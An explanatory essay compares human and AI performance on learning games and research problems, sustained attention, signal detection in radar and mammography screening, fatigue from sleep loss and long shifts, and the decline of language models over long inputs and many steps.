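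ARC Prize also considers energy. A participant's brain, at 20 watts, uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.6 cents, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. This figure is not comparable to Astra's $340, because OpenAI's price also has to cover chips, buildings, staff and profit. For a fair comparison, OpenAI would have to publish how much electricity Astra used.

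Energy use can be estimated better for a smaller system. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. It kept notes on each game's rules in its own files and ran for nine hours on a single Nvidia graphics card, without internet access. Cards of that type draw up to 600 watts, so the run needed at most about 5.4 kilowatt-hours, ignoring the rest of the computer. If it played 55 games, that is about 100 watt-hours per game. A human brain uses 3.3 watt-hours in ten minutes, the average time a participant had for each game.

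By this rough calculation, the machine used up to 30 times as much energy as the brain. The ratio falls to about 6 if we count the person's whole body, which uses around 100 watts. Both figures leave out the energy it took to train the model and to raise the person. People still use less energy, but the gap is far smaller than commercial prices suggest, and it could disappear if models continue to become more efficient.

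### Whether a perfect score shows general intelligence

OpenAI presented Astra as the beginning of the AGI era, according to TNW. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a player's actions always have the same effects, unlike in much of ordinary life.

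This is consistent with ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires a system to learn *any* skill as efficiently as a person. ARC-AGI-3 covers one kind of skill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, came to a similar conclusion in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the system impressive, especially its ability to build explicit models of how a game works, but says the key question is how robust that ability is.

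Still, the result removes one common argument for human superiority. Until 2026, people learned unfamiliar games from far less experience than machines did. GPT-6 Astra now needs less experience to learn short games with fixed rules than the people who solved them.

### Learning from experiments

In scientific research, every attempt can take hours of computing, so a good researcher learns as much as possible from each one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The study recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

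The person or model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt had a limit of 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and 120 hours in total. The experts first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and could not use AI to help design experiments.

At least two experts tried each problem, with an average of three, and the best attempt became the baseline. This is a higher standard than ARC-AGI-3's median, but with so few experts it is far from the best that any person could do.

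Jaffe and Sherburn compare learners by the computing time each needs to reach the same score. If an expert reaches that score in 40 hours and a model in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, which means the experts needed 7% of its computing time to match its final result.

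The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In the same runs, their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. A large saving in experience can correspond to a small improvement in the result, as on the flat part of a practice curve.

Here too, only the experiments use up the computing budget, so the models can think without drawing on it. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty range included no gain. Higher spending does not explain the models' advantage, since a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the experiments, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly in salary.

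The problems suited machines in one important way, because every submission quickly received a reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four of the problems, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts always had a score to work with, so they might also have done worse without one.

The transcripts also showed a weakness in how models interpret evidence. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its results varied, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component entirely new to the literature in any of the model or human submissions they classified.

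TasteVal also gave every participant a problem to solve, but researchers usually have to decide which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of that skill by asking models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77%.

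## Sustained attention

The people who tried ARC-AGI-3 got a new game every few minutes and a bonus for each one they solved. Many jobs offer much less variety. A radar operator, for example, may have to watch a nearly unchanging screen for hours and notice the one event that matters. Sustained attention, or vigilance, is the ability to keep detecting rare or unpredictable signals over a long period. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detections, or the slowing of responses, as the task goes on.

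Sustained attention is easy to confuse with selective attention, working memory and fatigue. Selective attention means picking out one source of information among several, such as one conversation at a party. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, treats sustained attention as selective attention kept up for a long time. Working memory holds information in mind for a few seconds while a person uses it, and some vigilance tasks depend on it more than others. Fatigue is a decline in performance or willingness to continue caused by earlier effort or lost sleep. Lost sleep makes a vigilance decrement worse, but rested people show one too, sometimes within minutes.

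### Mackworth's clock

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a blank clock face with a single hand that jumped forward one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour the hand jumped two steps, and the observer had to report it. These signals were brief and made up less than 1% of the hand's movements.

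In a study Mackworth published in 1948, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours to detect occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. The miss rate rose only slightly after that. Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes at a time.

A half-hour break reduced or removed the decline, but so did a telephone call or information about how well the observer was doing. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. Since a telephone call was enough to restore performance, half an hour of sustained attention can't be a limit set by the brain, and is instead a typical value for one dull task.

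### Shorter tests

Few laboratories can keep volunteers for two hours, so later researchers designed tests that take minutes. In the psychomotor vigilance task, introduced in 1985, a person presses a button whenever a timer starts running on the screen. Researchers count responses slower than half a second as lapses. They mainly use the test, which usually takes ten minutes or less, to study sleep loss.

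In the sustained attention to response task (SART), digits appear one after another, and the person presses a key for every digit except one, such as 3, instead of responding only to rare targets as in the usual test. People who make more errors on the SART also report more absent-minded mistakes in daily life. But pressing the key becomes a habit, so an error may mean that the person noticed the 3 but failed to stop the press. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, recommend a different test, in which most images stay on the screen for 0.8 seconds and the person responds to the few that stay for 1.12 seconds. People begin to detect fewer of these longer images within three minutes.

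The decline begins after three minutes on one task and half an hour on another, so no single figure describes how long people can pay attention. Anyone who claims that a machine outlasts human attention has to name the task.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for reporting

An observer who reports fewer signals late in a watch may have become worse at telling signals from other events, or may want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that every event gives the observer a randomly varying amount of evidence that it is a signal. Signals give more evidence on average, but other events sometimes give more than a signal does. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

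Reporting a real signal is a hit, and reporting one that isn't there is a false alarm. If H is the proportion of signals reported and F is the proportion of other events reported, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the average signal and the average non-signal. The threshold is *c*, which is higher for a stricter observer.

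Suppose an observer sees 100 signals and 900 other events at the start of a watch, and the same numbers later on:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80 | 90 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, if sensitivity has fallen | 70 | 150 | 1.49 | 0.22 |
| Later, if the threshold is stricter | 70 | 50 | 2.12 | 0.53 |

Hits fall from 80 to 70 in both cases, so we can tell which change took place only from the false alarms. Mackworth's figures for missed signals are not enough on their own.

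### Whether sensitivity really falls

The earliest studies to apply the theory, in 1963, disagreed. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter threshold, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found lower sensitivity. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues found lower sensitivity at the end of the watch in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies.

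In 2016 David Thomson and colleagues argued that many of these losses were artefacts. Observers in vigilance tests often raise almost no false alarms, and someone who starts with none can't have fewer later. A stricter threshold then reduces only hits, which lowers the calculated sensitivity. Researchers often replace a false-alarm rate of zero with a small number such as 1%, because z is infinite at zero. With that replacement, if hits fall from 80% to 70% and false alarms stay at zero, the calculated d′ drops from 3.17 to 2.85, even if only the threshold has changed.

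Thomson's group had people watch for words naming four-legged animals. For some participants, the list included names of other animals as lures, which provoked more false alarms. When the researchers compared only the responses to targets and lures, participants' threshold for responding still became stricter over time, but their sensitivity no longer declined.

Newer studies avoid the problem by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people report it at each strength. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, explain how to read the resulting S-shaped curve. A stricter threshold for reporting a signal shifts the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. When attention lapses completely, people miss even the most obvious signals, which lowers the top of the curve.

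McCarley and Yamani (2021) used this method in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* and found all three changes in 99 young adults. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) tested 356 people on a fast task with noisy images, chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity. They found a stricter threshold and more lapses over time, but decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity, and they traced the earlier finding of such a loss to an error in the statistical model.

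The best current evidence therefore suggests that observers become more reluctant to report signals and have more frequent lapses. Klein and Feltmate think sensitivity may still decline in some tasks, and want researchers to repeat the older comparisons with methods that avoid the artefact. The difference matters when comparing people with machines, because if an observer can still see the signals but has become reluctant to report them, new instructions may recover some of the missed ones.

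### Why people miss more as a watch goes on

According to resource depletion theory, keeping watch is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity, which only rest restores. The theory's best support comes from experiments in which harder tasks produce steeper declines. Parasuraman had people listen to sounds for 45 minutes, at either 15 or 30 a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than the rest, which required remembering the usual loudness. Sensitivity fell only among those who had to remember the loudness at the faster rate. However, McCarley and colleagues found no such decline at 40 events a minute.

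Other psychologists think a dull watch demands too little, so the mind wanders. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite experiments by Schwartzman and colleagues in which people had more thoughts unrelated to the task as their performance declined. This fits the rise in complete lapses, but it doesn't show whether the mind-wandering or the decline came first, because a person whose capacity was running out might also start to daydream.

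A third group of theories holds that people choose how much attention to give a task. In this view, they could be thinking about something more interesting, and they put in less effort when the benefit of watching no longer seems worth it. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested this on 595 students, who had to press a key whenever a 0 flashed up among Ds and backward Ds. The task had five blocks with ten-second pauses between them. In each pause, half the students saw their accuracy on the previous block, and the others saw only a countdown. Sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by only 0.03 with it.

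Both groups had the same amount of rest, so feedback is unlikely to have worked by restoring a depleted resource. This is the strongest of the three experiments because the researchers changed one thing and the decline almost vanished. But the task lasted only nine minutes, and several earlier studies found no benefit from feedback. People may well choose how much effort to make for nine minutes and still run short of some resource after two hours.

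A simpler cause of the stricter threshold may be that people tend to start a watch expecting more signals than they will get, and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of 30 studies that supports this. To that extent, the decrement is a form of learning, and a sensible one if a false alarm is as bad as a miss.

Klein and Feltmate, like Lupiáñez and colleagues, doubt that any one theory will explain every case. Jumping spiders show the decline too, but dolphins kept detecting tones for at least five days in one experiment, probably because they can sleep with half the brain at a time.

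### Radar, baggage and X-rays

Laboratory results have shaped working rules, such as the limits on how long airport screeners may look at X-ray images without a break. The evidence from actual workplaces is thin. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database but knew of only four earlier ones set in real work:

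- A British report from 1944 found that radar operators detected less after 30 minutes when searching for submarines and after 45 when searching for aircraft. It doesn't say how many operators took part.
- Sixteen radar operators who handled live air traffic with simulated data mixed in showed no decline.
- Airport screeners who could work for up to an hour found as many fake weapons as those who stopped after 20 minutes, although a decline did appear when bags came through quickly.
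- In Norway, radiologists detected about 5% fewer cancers by the hundredth mammogram after a break than at the start. They also recalled 19% fewer healthy women for further tests.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed mammograms from more than a million women in England, read by 360 specialists. The share of cancers the specialists found did not change as they read 200 cases in a row, which takes most of them more than two hours. The proportion of women they recalled dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. In part of the trial, two specialists read the same cases in opposite orders. Both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the later cases weren't simply easier.

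Probably the specialists became stricter about which women to recall, and those they stopped recalling hardly ever had cancer. In Norway, a similar shift may have caused readers to miss a few cancers. Neither result resembles the steep early decline on Mackworth's clock, and differences between the tasks could explain this. Readers can look at a mammogram for as long as they want, but the clock's double jump is over at once. The readers also chose when to take breaks, and they knew that a miss could harm a real patient.

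A machine that outperforms people late in a laboratory watch may therefore have little advantage in a job where people set their own pace.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

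People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because they adopt a stricter threshold for reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in threshold but no reliable change in sensitivity. People also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. The threshold shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. Few jobs provide such feedback, so laboratory experiments may overstate the shift. Small studies also reported the largest shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished.

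The effect does seem to occur in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the women whose images were read in that period had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work. The two settings differed in other ways besides how common cancer was, but the radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder when they thought the patients were real.

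This makes it easy to get a human baseline for AI wrong. Test sets often contain many cancers because having people read hundreds of healthy cases for each one is expensive. Suppose a program missed 20% of the cancers in this study, using a fixed threshold that doesn't become stricter after 300 healthy images in a row. It would look worse than the radiologists in the test session, who missed 12%, but better than the same group of radiologists at work, who missed 30%.

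### AI in Swedish breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to that standard or to screening with AI support in the MASAI trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

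| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in cancers detected was statistically significant, but the 12% difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, equivalent to about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2.

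Doctors call the share of cancers detected "sensitivity", but in signal detection theory it is only the hit rate. Here the hit rate rose while the false-alarm rate stayed at 1.5%, so a looser threshold can't explain the gain. By the formula above, d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. But the trial compared two ways of organising people's work, and radiologists still made every decision in the better one.

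In a separate British evaluation of 115,973 mammograms, Google's system detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader detected 43.7%, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. These shares are lower than the Swedish ones partly because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months after screening. The program also wrongly flagged 5.7% of healthy women, compared with 4.8% for the reader. If its threshold had been strict enough to match the reader's 4.8%, signal detection theory suggests it would have found about 51% of the cancers. Roughly a third of its lead therefore came from a looser threshold. The program does not get bored, but its threshold can still be wrong, and it needed resetting when hospitals tried the program on new cases.

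### How much of the gain comes from lapses

The Swedish result doesn't show whether the software made up for lapses in attention or helped radiologists recognise faint cancers. Lapses could in principle account for all of it. If radiologists can recognise 80.5% of cancers when they are attentive, and both readers' attention lapsed on 8.3% of examinations in the standard group, they would find 73.8% of cancers in that group. False alarms would fall only from 1.5% to 1.4%, too small a change for the trial to detect. But the figures would be the same if radiologists never lapsed and couldn't recognise the faintest cancers without help.

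Using two readers already guards against lapses. If their lapses were independent, each would have to lapse on 29% of examinations for both to lapse on 8.3%, which is hard to believe. A lower lapse rate would be enough if many cancers are visible to only one of the two readers.

Some of the gain probably comes from cancers that are hard to see. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in women with extremely dense breasts, where tissue can hide a tumour, screening detected 71.1% of cancers with AI support and 60% without. This is only weak evidence, because the share detected rose at other densities too. Inattention also doesn't explain every missed cancer. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women who developed cancer between screenings. They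 sorted the images into those that showed nothing, those with minimal signs and those with a cancer that the original readers should have caught. A lapse of attention is a likely explanation only for the last group.

The software may also have weakened the rare-target effect. In Norwegian data, the version used in the Swedish trial gave its highest score to 87% of the cancers found at screening. If about a tenth of examinations get that score, roughly one in twenty of those high-scoring examinations contains a cancer, compared with about one in 150 overall. A radiologist who knows the score has good reason to search longer and recall patients on weaker evidence, even if their attention never lapses.

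The trial introduced the scores, the help with detection and the change from two readers to one together, and the results Gommers and colleagues report don't include any measure of attention. Researchers could isolate lapses by inserting known cancers of varying visibility into normal work, with and without the software's help. Lapses would cause readers to miss some of the most obvious cancers as well as faint ones, so the share of the gain that came from obvious cancers would give a first estimate of how much of it came from preventing lapses.

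## Fatigue, and what happens to AI systems over long runs

Tired people have more lapses of attention than rested ones, and rest reverses the decline. Machines supposedly never get tired, which is one of the oldest arguments for giving them human work. To check that claim, it helps to separate four conditions that people call being tired:

- Mental fatigue follows a long stretch of demanding thought. The person could usually continue but would rather stop.
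- Sleepiness is the pressure to fall asleep. It builds up with hours awake, varies with the time of day, and goes away for long only with sleep.
- Muscular fatigue is a fall in the force or power that muscles can produce after exertion.
- Boredom is the wish to be doing something else. It can arrive before any effort and ends as soon as something interesting happens, so it isn't strictly fatigue.

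A lorry driver on an empty motorway at four in the morning may be mentally tired, sleepy and bored at once. Coffee will reduce the sleepiness for a while but won't relieve the boredom.

### Measuring fatigue

The simplest way to measure sleepiness is to ask people to rate their own. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which *Electrodermal Activity Is Sensitive to Sleep Deprivation* describes, runs from 1 for "very alert" to 9 for someone who is fighting sleep. The psychomotor vigilance task measures performance instead. People press a button whenever a timer starts, which happens at random intervals of 2 to 10 seconds. The task requires almost no learning, so a change in someone's score between Monday and Friday reflects their state rather than practice.

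Lapses, which are responses slower than half a second, are more informative than the average response time. Suppose a person responds 90 times, 80 of them in 250 milliseconds and 10 in a full second. The average is 333 milliseconds, which looks like mild slowing even though the person was badly late for one signal in nine. David Dinges, who invented the task, hypothesises that the mechanisms that start sleep keep interrupting a tired person's ability to stay alert, so responses become erratic instead of uniformly slow (summarised in the *Foreword* to a collection of papers in his honour). *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* (2025) counts responses slower than 3 seconds separately, as microsleeps, because the person's eyes are very probably closed.

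Researchers measure the effect of the work itself by plotting performance against time on task. *Functional Polymorphisms in Dopaminergic Genes Modulate Neurobehavioral and Neurophysiological Consequences*, for example, divides 100 trials of the vigilance task into five blocks of 20. If lapses are rare in the first block and common in the last, the task probably caused them, but a person who lapses often from the start probably arrived tired.

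Muscular fatigue has an equation. Critical power is roughly the highest power that a person's muscles can sustain without using up a fixed reserve of work. Above it, the time to exhaustion is:

t = W′ / (P − CP)

*P* is the power the person produces, *CP* is critical power and *W*′ is the reserve. A cyclist with a critical power of 250 watts and a reserve of 20,000 joules can hold 300 watts for 400 seconds and 350 watts for 200. Physiologists estimate both numbers by having the cyclist ride to exhaustion at several levels of power. The formula works best for efforts of a few minutes to a quarter of an hour. It sets no time limit on riding at critical power, but people doing so stop within about an hour because of heat, lack of fuel and other problems.

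No such equation exists for mental work. Psychologists have looked for a mental reserve that empties with use, but the evidence for one is poor. The effects of lost sleep are much better established.

### Two weeks of short sleep

*The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues, 2003) reports two laboratory experiments on 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. In one, the researchers randomly assigned participants to spend 4, 6 or 8 hours a night in bed for 14 nights. In the other, different participants went three nights without sleep. Both experiments began with three normal days and ended with three days of recovery.

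Performance got steadily worse over the two weeks in the 4-hour and 6-hour groups on every task, while the 8-hour group showed no reliable decline. The paper says that six hours or less is as bad as "up to" two nights without sleep, but the usual summary leaves out "up to". Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, a company's review of the study, explains that the 6-hour group ended up level with people who had missed one night.

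Van Dongen and colleagues found that lapses rose almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours at a stretch. Someone who spends six hours in bed is awake for at least 18 hours a day, which is 2.16 hours over that threshold and adds up to about 30 hours over two weeks. Four hours in bed gives about 58. Someone who skips one night and stays up until the next bedtime is awake for about 40 hours, or 24 over the threshold. By this count, the 6-hour group should do slightly worse than people who have missed one night, and the 4-hour group slightly worse than people who have missed two, which is close to what happened.

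The participants mostly didn't notice that their performance was getting worse. Their sleepiness ratings rose in the first few days and then barely changed while their performance kept falling, and the ratings didn't reliably distinguish four hours of sleep from six. People who say they have got used to short nights may therefore be right about how they feel but wrong about how well they are working.

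This is strong evidence that sleep loss causes lapses, because participants were randomly assigned to different amounts of sleep. But each group had only about a dozen people, all young and healthy, and the tasks were laboratory tests. Sleep loss might impair performance less in a job with more variety.

### Long shifts in intensive care

Junior doctors in the United States often work for 24 hours or more without a break, so researchers can check the effects of fatigue in hospitals. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) compared two schedules in six children's intensive care units. One included shifts of at least 24 hours, and the other limited shifts to 16 hours. Each unit used both schedules for eight months, in a randomised order. Physicians followed the junior doctors around the clock for 72,102 hours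 to record mistakes, and other physicians classified the mistakes without knowing which schedule was in use.

| | Shifts of 24 hours or more | Shifts of 16 hours or less |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep per week | 49.1 hours | 52.9 hours |
| Days with under 4 hours of sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per doctor | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |

*Extended Work Shifts and Neurobehavioral Performance in Resident-Physicians* (Rahman, Sullivan and Barger, 2021) reports that the shorter shifts made doctors less sleepy and significantly reduced their failures of attention. Yet doctors on the shorter shifts made serious errors 53% more often, after statistical adjustment for differences between units.

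Landrigan and colleagues suspect that workload was the cause. Shorter shifts left fewer doctors on duty at a time, so each had about 30% more patients. In an earlier trial, where the researchers added a doctor to keep the workload constant, long shifts led to 36% more serious errors than short ones. The new data give this explanation some support but can't confirm it. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, short shifts appeared to cut errors by 46%, but grouping the same numbers differently gave results ranging from a 26% cut to a 32% increase. The effect of shorter shifts also varied widely between units, with errors falling in one and rising nearly sixfold in another.

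Fatigue clearly impaired these doctors' attention. How much it harmed patients depended on staffing and perhaps on how well doctors handed over patients at the end of a shift, so a hospital can't predict its error rate from a vigilance test alone.

### The hungry judges

The most famous evidence that fatigue changes important decisions comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after a food break.

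Critics soon offered more ordinary explanations. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that prisoners with lawyers were more likely to appear soon after a break. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) used simulations to show that a sensible judge could produce much of the pattern without getting tired. Collins explains in *The “effect is too large” heuristic* that this argument assumes favourable rulings take longer and judges stop for a break when the next case won't fit. Suppose a favourable ruling takes seven minutes and a refusal takes five. A judge with six minutes left before lunch has time only for a refusal, so any ruling made in those six minutes will be a refusal.

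In *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, an article in Nautilus, the psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that the drop is too large to have a psychological cause. Its size is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but doesn't show what caused it.

Two of the original researchers and their colleagues later analysed 804 new rulings from the same setting in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). The share of prisoners granted parole still fell over a session, this time from 60% to around 30%. The drop appeared both among prisoners with lawyers and among those without. The researchers also found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length. Officials told them that the prison service set the order of cases at random, and judges received each file only just before ruling on it, which would make it hard to plan breaks around long cases.

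So the order of cases probably matters, though about half as much as the original study suggested. Meier and colleagues list mental fatigue, hunger and bad mood as possible causes but didn't test which was responsible. Because a food break could relieve all three, the effect isn't evidence of fatigue in particular.

Chatziathanasiou objects in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (2022) that legal writers cite the study of hungry judges to promote automated decisions, even though the effect is doubtful. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues make a similar assumption about fatigue in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which proposes a system that passes hard cases to a human expert but takes over as the expert tires. In one simulated example, the expert's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% and then falls towards 70%, but the researchers chose these numbers rather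 than measuring them in real experts. The English mammogram readers would not fit this curve, because they found as large a share of cancers late in a run of 200 cases as at the start, so a hospital should measure how its own staff perform over a shift before it uses such a system.

### Ego depletion

For years, many psychologists thought that self-control draws on a limited supply of willpower, so that resisting one temptation leaves less for the next. Roy Baumeister and colleagues named this effect ego depletion in 1998. In a typical experiment, participants do two tasks in a row, and the first task requires self-control for only half of them. If that half does worse on the second task, the researchers conclude that their willpower has run low.

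Hagger and Chatzisarantis's meta-analysis of published studies found a medium-sized effect of 0.62 standard deviations, as they recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (2016). But journals prefer positive results, so published studies may give a biased picture. When other researchers corrected for this, the effect was close to zero. *Cognitive Reserve?*, a review, reports that one correction method reversed it.

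Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a test in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, and it found no effect. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* describes another large project that also found no effect. Kathleen Vohs later led a multi-laboratory test that found an effect near zero.

Defenders of the theory blame the tasks used in the replications. In Baumeister's version, people first made a habit of crossing out every letter *e* in a text, then had to break it by following complicated new rules on a page that was hard to read. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that the 23 laboratories kept the complicated rules but left out the habit-forming step and the hard-to-read page, so the task may not have demanded much self-control. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*,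 argue that the later test doesn't settle the question either.

The objection is fair for the individual tests, but a theory about everyday willpower should still hold when the task changes. If the effect is real, it is probably small. This is not evidence against mental fatigue after a full day's work, because the first task in these experiments usually lasts only minutes.

### Fatigue as a signal of opportunity cost

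In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed an explanation for why people feel tired after hours of paperwork that doesn't depend on a store of willpower running out. A person can concentrate on only one or two demanding things at a time, so someone working on a spreadsheet gives up other activities, such as eating, talking to a friend or looking for a better job. Economists call the value of the best alternative the opportunity cost. In Kurzban and colleagues' account, the feeling of effort grows as the alternatives become more attractive than the task, and it prompts the person to switch.

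The two accounts make different predictions. If fatigue is a feeling that depends on whether the work is worth doing, a bonus should relieve it, but a bonus can't refill an empty store. On the opportunity-cost account, a phone within reach should make the same work more tiring because it offers something better to do. This account also explains why someone too tired to fill in another form can go home and spend three hours on a difficult piano piece. It fits the vigilance experiments in which a telephone call, or feedback on accuracy, nearly stopped the decline.

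The theory that mental fatigue is a signal to switch tasks explains sleepiness less well. People who have been awake for 40 hours have lapses in attention even when they badly want to do well, and no bonus keeps them awake indefinitely. Something physical may also build up during long mental work. In 2022 Antonius Wiehler and colleagues found more glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal, in the prefrontal cortex of people who had done hard mental tasks for more than six hours than in people who had done easy ones. Fatigue could still be a signal to switch tasks that partly reflects the work of clearing away such by-products.

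A language model that processes invoices has no other, more attractive task to distract it. The chips it runs on have other uses, but the company that owns them, not the model, weighs those uses.

### Whether AI systems tire

A language model's weights don't change as it works, so the millionth user of the day gets the same model as the first. The model therefore doesn't tire from one run to the next, but the quality of its work can fall considerably within a run.

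Part of the decline comes from the amount of text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, with 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens of input. Nearly all did worse with the longer input. MiniMax M2, one of the best, dropped from 95% to 89%. Many models also invented more answers, and GLM 4.5 Air's rate rose from 3% to 12%. The only model that didn't decline scored below 30% at both lengths, so it had little room to get worse.

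The number of steps matters too. If a system completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete with success rate *s* is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to show that tiny improvements in accuracy allow much longer tasks. The formula also means that falling success on longer tasks is not by itself a sign of anything like fatigue. A coin is less likely to land heads 20 times in a row than twice in a row, even though its chance of heads is the same on every throw. A decline comparable to fatigue requires *p* itself to fall during the run.

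Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked the model to add its number to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they compared, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns with no mistakes. The models also became less accurate on individual turns as the task went on.

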